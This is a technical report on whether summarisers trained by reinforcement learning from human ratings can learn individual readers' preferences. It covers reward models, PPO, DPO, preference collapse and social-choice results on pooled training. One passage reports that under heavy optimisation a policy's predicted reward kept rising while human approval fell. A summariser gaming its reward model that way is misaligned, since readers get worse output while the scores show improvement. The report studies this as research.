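# Can a summariser trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings remember what individual readers want?

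## How is a summariser trained on human ratings, and where could it store a reader's preferences?

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that keeps the important content of a longer one. Most summarisers today are large language models, which are neural networks trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word. Developers often refine such a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate summaries, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the summariser learns to write text that the second model scores highly. On average, people prefer the resulting summaries, but it is less clear what the method does for any particular person.

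If Alice has spent weeks reading about civilian suffering in a war while Bob has followed the battles, a good summary for Alice of a news article covering both will differ a good deal from a good summary for Bob. Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues (2024), in *PerSEval*, borrow this example from Vansh and colleagues (2023) to argue that what is important in a document depends on who reads it. Their paper is mainly about a way of measuring personalisation, but its review of related work also covers summarisers that learn from human preferences by reinforcement learning. They write that it is "still to be probed and not quite clear" whether these models can explicitly "remember" the preferences of individuals, or even of groups with similar interests. They add that researchers had evaluated such models on accuracy alone, meaning how close the model's summary is to a reference summary written by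 a person.

In this report, a summariser remembers Alice's preferences if something she did earlier, such as rating summaries or reading articles, brings her later summaries closer to what she wants without changing Bob's in the same way. A summariser that improves for everybody because Alice helped rate its output does not meet this definition. A rater is a person whose judgements train the system, and a reader is a person for whom the system writes a summary. Alice could be both, but in the best-known systems the raters were paid contractors who did not later use the system as readers.

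### The pipeline of 2020

One of the two systems that Dasgupta and colleagues had in mind comes from OpenAI. Summarisers are usually trained to imitate summaries that people wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, were dissatisfied with this method. It doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so training may penalise an invented fact no more than a harmless synonym. The model also learns to copy bad summaries along with good ones. OpenAI's post about the work, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, divides the alternative into four steps: train an initial summariser, collect human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and fine-tune the summariser against that reward model.

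For the initial summariser, the team used the TL;DR dataset, which contains about three million posts from the discussion site Reddit with short summaries ("too long; didn't read") written by the posters. They kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word. More than half of these posts came from one forum about relationships. The models had the same design as GPT-3, with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, also called weights. Each model received the forum's name and the post's title and text, followed by the marker "TL;DR:", and learned to predict the poster's summary. The trained model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model that makes decisions; here, it assigns a probability to each possible summary of a given document.

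The team hired contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies to make the comparisons. Before seeing the post, a rater wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean. The rater then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale their confidence that one summary was better than the other. The released data contain 64,832 such comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), the description that accompanies the release, prints a sample record containing the post, the two summaries, the rater's choice and confidence, and an anonymous code for the rater.

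Those codes later made it possible to count how many comparisons each rater had made. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), a study that reuses part of the data, selects the 40 most active raters and still has comparisons from others, so more than 40 people took part. Those 40 supplied 38,065 of the comparisons that the study kept for training, and the ten most active supplied 23,299 of these. The top ten therefore averaged more than two thousand judgements each, which seems enough to learn something about a person's taste. Stiennon and colleagues' models could not learn individual tastes because none of them received the rater's code as input.

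### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model turns comparisons into a score. Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of the supervised summariser and added a final layer that outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $x$ is the document, $y$ is a summary of it and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters. To connect this number with human choices they used the form of the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items by pairwise comparison. The probability that a person prefers summary $y_1$ to summary $y_2$ is

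$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)}+e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring summary a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every summary of a document doesn't change it. For convenience, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scale so that the reference summaries had an average score of zero.

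Training consists of adjusting $\theta$ so that the choices the raters actually made become as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the summary that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one that he or she rejected, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all comparisons in the data. If Alice prefers $y_1$ and Bob prefers $y_2$ for the same article, the two judgements pull the same pair of scores in opposite directions.

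Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on edited summaries. When they swapped who did what in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. They also had raters make small edits to improve summaries. When these edits made a summary shorter, the larger model scored the improved version higher in fewer than two cases out of three, while human judges preferred it in about three out of four. The model was biased towards longer summaries. This bias applies to every summary the model scores, so it works against a reader who wants a single line.

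### From a reward to a policy

The last step is to change the policy so that its summaries score higher. Write $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, gives to summary $y$ of document $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ for the supervised model from which it started (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). The objective is

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\, r_\theta(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)\Big)$$

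The first term is the expected reward, the average score of summaries that the policy itself produces. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another; here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over summaries from the current policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, and was 0.05 in the main runs.

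The penalty discourages the policy from always writing the same kind of summary and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second function proved very important when the team used an earlier reward model to train several policies with different values of $\beta$ and asked raters to compare the results with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the predicted scores kept rising while human approval fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries.

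How does a score change a network? The simplest method is the policy gradient. The policy writes a summary $y$ of document $x$. Call its score after subtracting the penalty $R(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The parameters then move by

$$\phi \;\leftarrow\; \phi + \eta\,\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)$$

Here $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make this summary more probable, $\eta$ is the step size, and $b(x)$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the policy's expected score on this document. The update makes a summary more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below.

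The rule works because, averaged over the policy's summaries, the step points in the direction that raises the objective fastest. The expected score is the sum over all summaries of $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)R(x,y)$, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Subtracting the baseline makes individual steps vary less without changing the average step, since the probabilities always sum to one. The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\phi$, but this adds a term to the gradient that averages to zero for the same reason.

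Suppose the policy happens to write a summary of the war article that focuses on the civilians, and the summary scores above the baseline. Because all readers share the parameters $\phi$, the update makes summaries of that kind more likely the next time anyone submits this article or a similar one.

Stiennon and colleagues used a refinement, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works token by token. A separate network estimates the baseline as the summary is generated, and the algorithm uses each batch of summaries for several updates. To limit these updates, PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio between the new and old probability of each choice outside a narrow band around 1. Training ran for a million summaries, which took about 320 GPU-days for the larger model, equivalent to 320 graphics processors running for one day. Since reinforcement learning needs documents but no reference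 summaries, the team could draw on a wider set of 287,790 posts.

It is possible to write down exactly which policy would maximise the objective if training were perfect:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\exp(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta)$ over all summaries, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective for a single document gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi_\phi$ equals $\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the optimum.

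The best policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and grows faster when $\beta$ is smaller, then rescales the results so they sum to one. If only two summaries existed and the starting model rated them equally likely, one with a reward 0.1 higher would get a probability of 52% at $\beta=1$ and 88% at $\beta=0.05$. Real training only approximates this optimum, because the network has limited capacity and sees a limited number of samples.

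Solving the formula for the reward gives $r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^{*}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term cancels when two summaries of the same document are compared, so a developer can put the policy's probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* builds on DPO and adds the user, $u$, as a third argument to the reward.

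The 2020 equations have no such argument. Only the document and the summary can vary between requests. For their final evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues also removed chance by having the policy take the most probable token at every step, so Alice and Bob would have received identical summaries of the war article.

### How far the raters agreed

The method succeeded by its own standard, which was mainly human preference. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for their greater length. The remark that such systems had only been tested for accuracy is therefore not quite fair to this one. But the percentages pool all raters' choices, so they don't show whether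 any one rater got summaries closer to his or her own taste.

How often the raters agreed with one another is more relevant to Alice and Bob. Stiennon and colleagues measured this on pairs of summaries from the same model, so that differences in quality between models would not inflate the figures. Raters choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

| Who or what is compared | Summaries by the 6.7B supervised model | Summaries by the 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning |
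|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| A rater and the 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| A rater and ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| A rater and summary length | 56.9% | 55.8% |

ROUGE, the most common measure of accuracy, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with the reference summary. It predicted a rater's choice no better than summary length did on the supervised model's output, and no better than chance on the trained policy's output. The reward model predicted the choice about as well as a second human rater did. Raters seem to agree less often once the summaries are uniformly good, but the 60.4% agreement rate has a standard error of almost six points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

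If raters judge independently, the highest accuracy possible for a model that does not know who is judging lies somewhere between 71% and 82%. The best such model would always pick the summary most raters would pick. It would match a randomly chosen rater 71% of the time if some comparisons were unanimous and the others split evenly, and 82% of the time if every comparison divided the raters about 82 to 18. The 70.8% is therefore not a ceiling that the reward model has reached, and some of the model's errors are probably ones that better training could remove without any knowledge of the rater.

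When two raters disagreed, as they did in 29% of cases, they may have been careless or unsure, which would leave the summariser nothing to remember, or they may have wanted different things. There are signs of both. On comparisons that several people had judged, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as we would expect if some of the disagreement were noise. The researchers agreed with each other in 73% of cases on one set of comparisons, but in about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons.

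In an example that Stiennon and colleagues picked for its difficulty, however, the raters' disagreement may reflect different preferences. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress and is having trouble with her bridesmaids. One summary covers both worries but misstates the first. The other is correct but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three the second. Raters would split this way if some consistently cared more about coverage and others about correctness, and a summariser could in principle learn which a given reader prefers. Agreement rates alone cannot show how much of the 29% comes from such consistent differences.

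The pipeline also discouraged differences of taste among raters. The stated task was to produce summaries as good as possible by the researchers' own judgement, and the raters stood in for the researchers, who lacked the time to do the rating themselves. Raters got written criteria in rough order of importance, with the essence of the post near the top and style at the bottom. They practised on examples the researchers had already judged, and kept the work only if they agreed with the researchers often enough. Stiennon and colleagues call deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward" and expect serious disagreement in more complex tasks. Dasgupta and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that what is important depends on the reader. Data from raters who have learned a common standard will probably understate how much untrained readers differ.

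### Fewer comparisons, and no people

*Make The Most of Prior Data* (Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues, 2022) describes another summariser, which improves while in use and was meant to learn from much less feedback. It offers the user two summaries of a document, learns which one they prefer, and updates both the reward model and the policy. The policy is extractive, meaning that it decides for each sentence in the document whether to keep it. The training uses PPO with a KL penalty, as in the OpenAI work.

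The main idea is to mix the few new documents with old ones from the earlier training data. Choosing the old documents at random made the summariser worse. Choosing ones that it had summarised poorly, or ones that resembled the new documents, helped. After 64 rounds of feedback on a set of Reddit posts, the summariser reached a ROUGE-1 score (the overlap in single words) of 28.6 when it reused similar documents, against 26.0 without reuse. On a set of US congressional bills the gain was smaller, from 29.4 to 30.3 after 96 rounds.

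Efficiency of this kind would help a system that must learn from one reader's occasional clicks, but the experiment used a program in place of readers. The program preferred whichever summary had the higher ROUGE score against the reference, except in a tenth of cases, where it chose at random. Each document had only one reference summary, so there was in effect one user with one taste. The final evaluation also used ROUGE, so the complaint that researchers had looked only at accuracy is correct here. The reward model also learned from artificial pairs in which the longer summary always counted as better, on the grounds that people tend to find longer summaries clearer. A user who wanted short summaries would have had to overcome that bias from the first click.

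### What has changed since

Both systems are now old, but the results of the first have held up well. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's results scale with model size, starting from the freely available Pythia models. Versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released, so the method does not depend on details known only to OpenAI.

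By 2025 and 2026, few developers were training models only to summarise. People ask a general-purpose assistant for summaries, as they do for translations or code. The developer trains the assistant first on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then on preferences, using either a reward model and reinforcement learning or DPO and its relatives. Much of the feedback now comes from other language models that apply written guidelines. A large part of the reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether a proof or software is correct, but the quality of a summary is hard to check this way.

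Stiennon and colleagues' summariser accepted at most 512 tokens of input, barely enough for the post it was summarising. Current assistants accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, which leaves ample room for information about the user. Several also store notes about a user from one conversation to the next.

### Three places for a preference

A preference can affect Alice's next summary only if it is available to the policy when the policy writes that summary. It could be in the policy's weights, in an input or module specific to her, or in the text the policy receives with the article.

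The 2020 pipeline stores everything it learns in weights. The reward model is normally set aside when training ends, so what it learned about the raters survives only to the extent that it changed the policy. Capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle, since billions of parameters can hold a great deal of information. Retrieval is harder, because even if training on Alice's judgements left a distinct mark in the weights, something in the input would have to activate it for her but not for Bob. The document can sometimes do this for a group. The OpenAI models received the name of the forum, so they could in principle have learned one style for a legal forum and another for a pet forum, but they could not have distinguished between two people reading the same post. Weights are also hard to edit. Removing Alice's preference at her request would require finding it first, and later training on other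 people's feedback may erode it without her asking. Nguyen and colleagues mention that a long stream of feedback might cause this erosion, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A reader-specific module stores a reader's preferences separately from what all readers share. It can be as small as a vector, a list of numbers that the system looks up by the reader's identity. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each person a vector inside the reward model, where it weights features of a text. The model learns these features from everyone's comparisons, because one person's are seldom enough to train a whole reward model. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* instead gives the learned vectors to the policy, with a generic vector for new readers.

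A vector inside the reward model affects Alice's summaries only if a policy is optimised against her version of the reward, or if the system uses the reward model when it writes. The second option is feasible. As an alternative to reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues had a supervised model write many summaries and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. If the reward model stored Alice's preferences, this procedure could produce summaries that suit her even though the policy stored nothing about her.

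The third place is the context window, the text that a language model can take into account at one time. Software can put a sentence such as "this reader follows the situation of civilians" before the article, or a list of the last twenty articles Alice opened, or a few summaries she liked. Storing a preference this way takes no training, and Alice can read, correct or delete it. The preference lasts only as long as the software saves the text and inserts it again with each request, so a strict reader could object that the software, rather than the policy, remembers Alice.

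A reader's preferences can be stored outside the weights, in a vector or a note, but they affect the summary only if the weights have learned to respond to them. A policy that was never rewarded for attending to such information may ignore it. The summarisers of 2020 and 2022 had neither a module nor a note for the reader, so anything they kept about an individual reader would have to be in the weights that all readers shared.

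## What does a policy learn when nothing tells it who is reading?

A policy that receives only the article must give Alice and Bob the same probabilities for every summary. If $u$ stands for the reader,

$$P(y\mid x,u)=\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\qquad\text{for every } u$$

Perfect training would not help, because the formula for the best policy does not depend on $u$. The policy's responsiveness, which is how much its summaries differ between readers relative to how much the readers' wishes differ, is therefore zero.

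If the policy picks its words at random according to their probabilities, Alice and Bob may still receive different summaries by chance, but they are as likely to get each other's preferred summaries as their own.

The two cases below use invented numbers to show which summaries this single distribution favours. In both, $\beta$ is 0.1, the starting model gives every candidate summary the same probability, and training reaches the optimum.

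### A majority of 58%

In the first case the article has two possible summaries, one about the battles and one about the civilians. Of the raters, 60% are like Bob and prefer the battle summary with probability 0.9. The other 40% are like Alice and prefer it with probability 0.1. In the pooled data the battle summary wins a share of

$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$$

A reward model without information about who is judging can at best reproduce this share. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* proves this for any document and any pair of summaries in the training data. The Bradley-Terry formula turns 58% into a reward gap of $\log(0.58/0.42)=0.32$. Dividing this gap by $\beta$ and taking the exponential gives the optimal policy's odds, about 25 to 1, so it writes the battle summary 96% of the time.

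The same proof describes the result as majority voting. Strictly speaking, the reward model preserves the size of the minority, and it is the optimisation of the policy that nearly eliminates it. How much of the minority survives depends on $\beta$:

| Policy | Bob gets the summary he prefers | Alice gets the summary she prefers | Average over readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, $\beta=1$ | 58% | 42% | 52% |
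| Pooled, $\beta=0.1$ | 96% | 4% | 59% |
| Told who is reading, $\beta=0.1$ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With the value of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, Alice would get the civilian summary about once in 600 requests. With no penalty she would never get it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this outcome preference collapse, and notes that a split of 51% to 49% is enough to cause it. The paper proposes a different penalty, under which the policy's probabilities match the preferences in the reward model. In this example the result would be the first row of the table. The summaries are more varied, but they are not personalised to Alice or anyone else. The average reader is slightly worse off than under the lopsided policy, because Bob now often gets the civilian summary.

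The pooled estimate of 0.58 is also further from the truth for Alice than for Bob. Her true value is 0.1, so the estimate is off by 0.48, while his is 0.9, so it is off by 0.32. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* proves that the smaller group always has the larger error, and that the error grows with the size of the majority.

If a developer gave the reward model each rater's identity but left the policy as it was, the policy would train against a reward that depends on something it cannot observe. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best it can do is maximise the average reward over readers. Bob's reward gap is $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.2$ in favour of the battle summary, and Alice's is 2.2 against it, so the average gap is $0.6\times2.2-0.4\times2.2=0.44$. The policy would write the battle summary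 99% of the time, and Alice would do worse than before. The policy itself needs the information about the reader, and even that may not be enough, because a model can learn to ignore it. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found this in reward models.

Small disadvantages of this kind add up when readers differ in several ways. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes this point about readers who are in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. If 60% of readers share the majority preference on each of the three, and the three preferences are independent, a policy that follows every majority fully suits only 22% of readers.

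### A compromise that nobody asked for

The second case adds a third candidate, a mixed summary that covers both the battles and the civilians. Half the raters are like Bob and half are like Alice. Each rater gives a reward of 2 to their favourite, 1.5 to the mixed summary and 0 to the other group's favourite.

When raters compare the mixed summary with the battle summary, those like Bob choose the mixed one with probability $\sigma(1.5-2)=0.38$ and those like Alice with probability $\sigma(1.5-0)=0.82$. The average is 0.60, and by symmetry the mixed summary also wins 60% of comparisons with the civilian one. The pooled reward model therefore scores it 0.40 higher than either alternative, and the policy writes it about 96% of the time, although neither group of raters likes it best.

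The mixed summary is a reasonable choice for a single policy, because its average reward is 1.5, compared with 1 for either of the others. But a policy that knew who was reading could give almost everyone a summary worth 2. Preferences for length may work similarly. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of one group that wants detailed answers and another that wants concise ones, and notes that a pooled reward model averages the two.

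The compromise wins here only because raters sometimes choose against their own taste. Raters like Bob choose the mixed summary over their favourite 38% of the time because they like it nearly as much, and those choices are the evidence in the data that they don't mind it. If every rater always chose the summary with the higher reward, all three summaries would tie. If, in addition, 60% of raters were like Bob, the battle summary would come first, with 60% of the votes against each rival, even though the mixed summary would still have the highest average reward. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a similar example, in which a compromise option has the highest total utility but is never the best for any single query, and pooled training doesn't select it. Whether pooling favours compromises or suppresses them therefore depends on how consistently people choose.

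### Pooled training as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found a general rule behind such cases. They call anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", which includes the rater's identity and the criterion the rater had in mind. They proved that pooled preference learning ranks the alternatives by Borda count, a voting rule that, in its usual form, gives each candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

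Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer summary $a$ to summary $b$, and let there be $n$ summaries. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share of the vote, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$, where a summary compared with itself counts as one half. The reward model minimises the loss from the previous section, and at the minimum a small change in any score $r(a)$ makes no difference to the loss. If the data contain every pair equally often, this requires that

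$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_b p(a,b)$$

for every summary $a$. The right-hand side is $n$ times the Borda count. The left-hand side is the number of wins the reward model predicts, and it is larger for summaries with higher scores. The order of the scores must therefore be the order of the Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every summary any score.

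Borda count largely ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it is equivalent to replacing each person's utility for an option with its percentile in that person's ranking, then averaging. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, but a few need the grant badly. Training on everyone's pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it would benefit users more on average than leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving extreme preferences their full weight could also be dangerous.

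Pooling people's ratings still ranks the options by average utility if individual deviations from that average are random, independent of one another, and drawn from the same distribution for every option. This seems to describe careless rating fairly well, but not a reader's lasting preference for reading about civilians rather than battles.

Adding an option that nobody ranks first can change the winner of a Borda count. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Three of the five prefer blue to either other colour, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 because everyone ranks it above green. If green were not an option, blue would win.

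What a summariser learns therefore depends on which summaries the developer showed the raters. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three possible responses. Raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two the policy prefers, even with unlimited data.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tests whether this matters with real opinions by treating the answer options in 19 Pew Research Center surveys as the alternatives. It reports that a different mix of comparisons could change the pooled ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top choice for 136. In half of the 306, a fairly modest change in the mix was enough. The mix made no difference for the other four-fifths of the questions, and survey answers are only a rough stand-in for summaries.

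Shirali and colleagues also give an example about summary length. One third of readers give a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third reverse this, giving 4 to short and 0 to long. The last third give 1 to medium and 0 to the other two. Medium has the lowest average reward but comes first in the pooled ranking, which they call mediocrity promotion. The effect here is smaller than it sounds, since the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each rival. With $\beta=0.1$ and a neutral starting model, the pooled policy would write the medium summary 36% of the time, while a policy that maximised the average reward would write it less than 2% of the time. Most of the damage therefore comes from failing to favour the long and short summaries.

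How bad can the pooled choice be? *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives an upper limit. Let every person's utility lie between 0 and 1, and let raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with utility differences multiplied by a number $k$, which is larger when people choose more decisively. The best option's average utility is then at most

$$\left(\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}\right)^2$$

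times that of the Borda winner. The limit is 1.7 for $k=2$, which corresponds to the range of rewards in the second case above, and 6.4 for $k=5$. It compares the pooled choice with the best single option for everybody. It does not cover the further loss from giving Alice and Bob the same summary.

Theorists disagree about how often these problems arise in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as a known defect of pooled training that it can reject an option that would beat every other in a straight majority vote, as blue does in the colour example. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, that the method does choose such an option if a single person labels each comparison, though neither result helps Alice if she is in the minority.

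Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that pooling also gives readers a reason to exaggerate. If raters with Alice's preferences in the first case never chose the battle summary, instead of choosing it one time in ten, its share would fall from 58% to 54%, and the policy would write the civilian summary 17% of the time instead of 4%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which one person chosen at random decides for everybody. A system that served each reader separately would also remove the incentive, because Alice's ratings would affect only her own summaries.

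### What anonymous ratings leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no training method can recover even the readers' average utility from pooled comparisons, however many it has. Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to a much wider class of assumptions about how people choose.

The first case shows why. The battle summary won 58% of comparisons and also had the higher average reward. In a different population, 80% of people might prefer the battle summary with probability 0.725, and the other 20% with probability 0.001. It would again win 58% of comparisons, but the civilian summary's average reward would be higher by 0.61 because the minority's preference is so strong. The two datasets would look the same, so no method could use them to distinguish the populations.

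Even a little information about the raters helps a lot. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that knowing which pairs of judgements came from the same person is enough to estimate how much people differ and to approximately correct the training for those differences. Suppose each rater in the first case judged the same two summaries twice, without remembering the first answer. If all raters had the same mild preference of 58%, they would repeat their answer 51% of the time. If they were divided into people like Bob and people like Alice, they would repeat it 82% of the time. One person's ranking of three summaries also contains linked judgements, which fits the argument by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, for three-way preferences instead of comparisons between two options.

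Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context without any such links. Their reward model outputs a range of scores for each text instead of a single score, and they calculate the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. They tested it on chatbot conversations that raters had judged partly for helpfulness and partly for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two without labelling them. A low share is a useful warning sign that a dataset contains conflicting standards. But the method does not separate random error from differences of taste, so a wide range of scores could also come from careless raters.

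*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also measured the effect of pooling with an eight-billion-parameter language model. The experiment used real chatbot answers and three kinds of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium texts. A pooled reward model agreed with the average reward of the three in 89.6% of test cases. This rose to 93.9% when the training data contained only labels on which all three kinds of user agreed. Such labels are informative because users are more likely to agree when the average preference is strong. The difference was only about four percentage points, but both figures measure agreement with a single average for everybody, so the experiment doesn't measure what each kind of user lost by not having their own model.

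### Agreement among raters of summaries

Much of this theory concerns abstract options, but Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked at actual disagreements about summaries, using comparisons released by OpenAI. In one pair, all 22 raters preferred the same summary. In another, about a road trip across the United States, raters split 11 to 11. Both summaries included the question of whether to revisit childhood memories or see new places, and the longer one also included a question about the best route.

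Gooding and Mansoor took the comparisons that more than one person had judged and drew four training sets of 2,000 from them. One set had the highest agreement between judges, one had the lowest, one matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the full spread of agreement was the most accurate and learned fastest. The one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst.

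They then compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
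| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Alice and Bob differ on relevance, the selection of important content. The model trained only on unanimous or nearly unanimous choices did worse on relevance than the one also trained on contested choices. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that models learn superficial features from easy comparisons, since people agree most when one summary is plainly worse. When they used the reward models to train a small summariser, the set with the full spread of agreement again gave the best ROUGE scores and the low-agreement set gave the worst. The random set had a similar mix of agreement to the full-spread set, so the differences between those two probably mean little.

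The low-agreement set failed, as the theory predicts for a pooled model. If 11 people choose one summary and 11 the other, the best-fitting reward gap is zero, and the model learns only that the two are equally good. This would happen whether the 22 people chose carelessly or had lasting differences in taste. Gooding and Mansoor's models did not receive the raters' codes, so we can't tell from the study which was the case. The study also used the same measures of success for all readers.

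Park and colleagues did use the codes. They took the five most active raters in the same data, with 5,373 training comparisons each, and compared a pooled reward model with personalised ones and with a version that sorted the raters into two clusters. With a language model of eight billion parameters, the pooled model predicted the raters' choices less accurately than the best personalised and clustered versions, by a statistically significant margin. So some of the disagreement was consistent enough for a model to learn, even among contractors who had learned a common standard. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried something similar with 21 raters and a smaller model. Their pooled model chose correctly 52.1% of the time, and the models for two clusters 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are so close to the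 50% expected by chance that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pooling.

### When the document gives a hint

A forum's name or a document's topic can hint at who is reading. The pooled reward model reproduces the vote share separately for each document, so if different people rate different kinds of document, it can learn a different preference for each kind.

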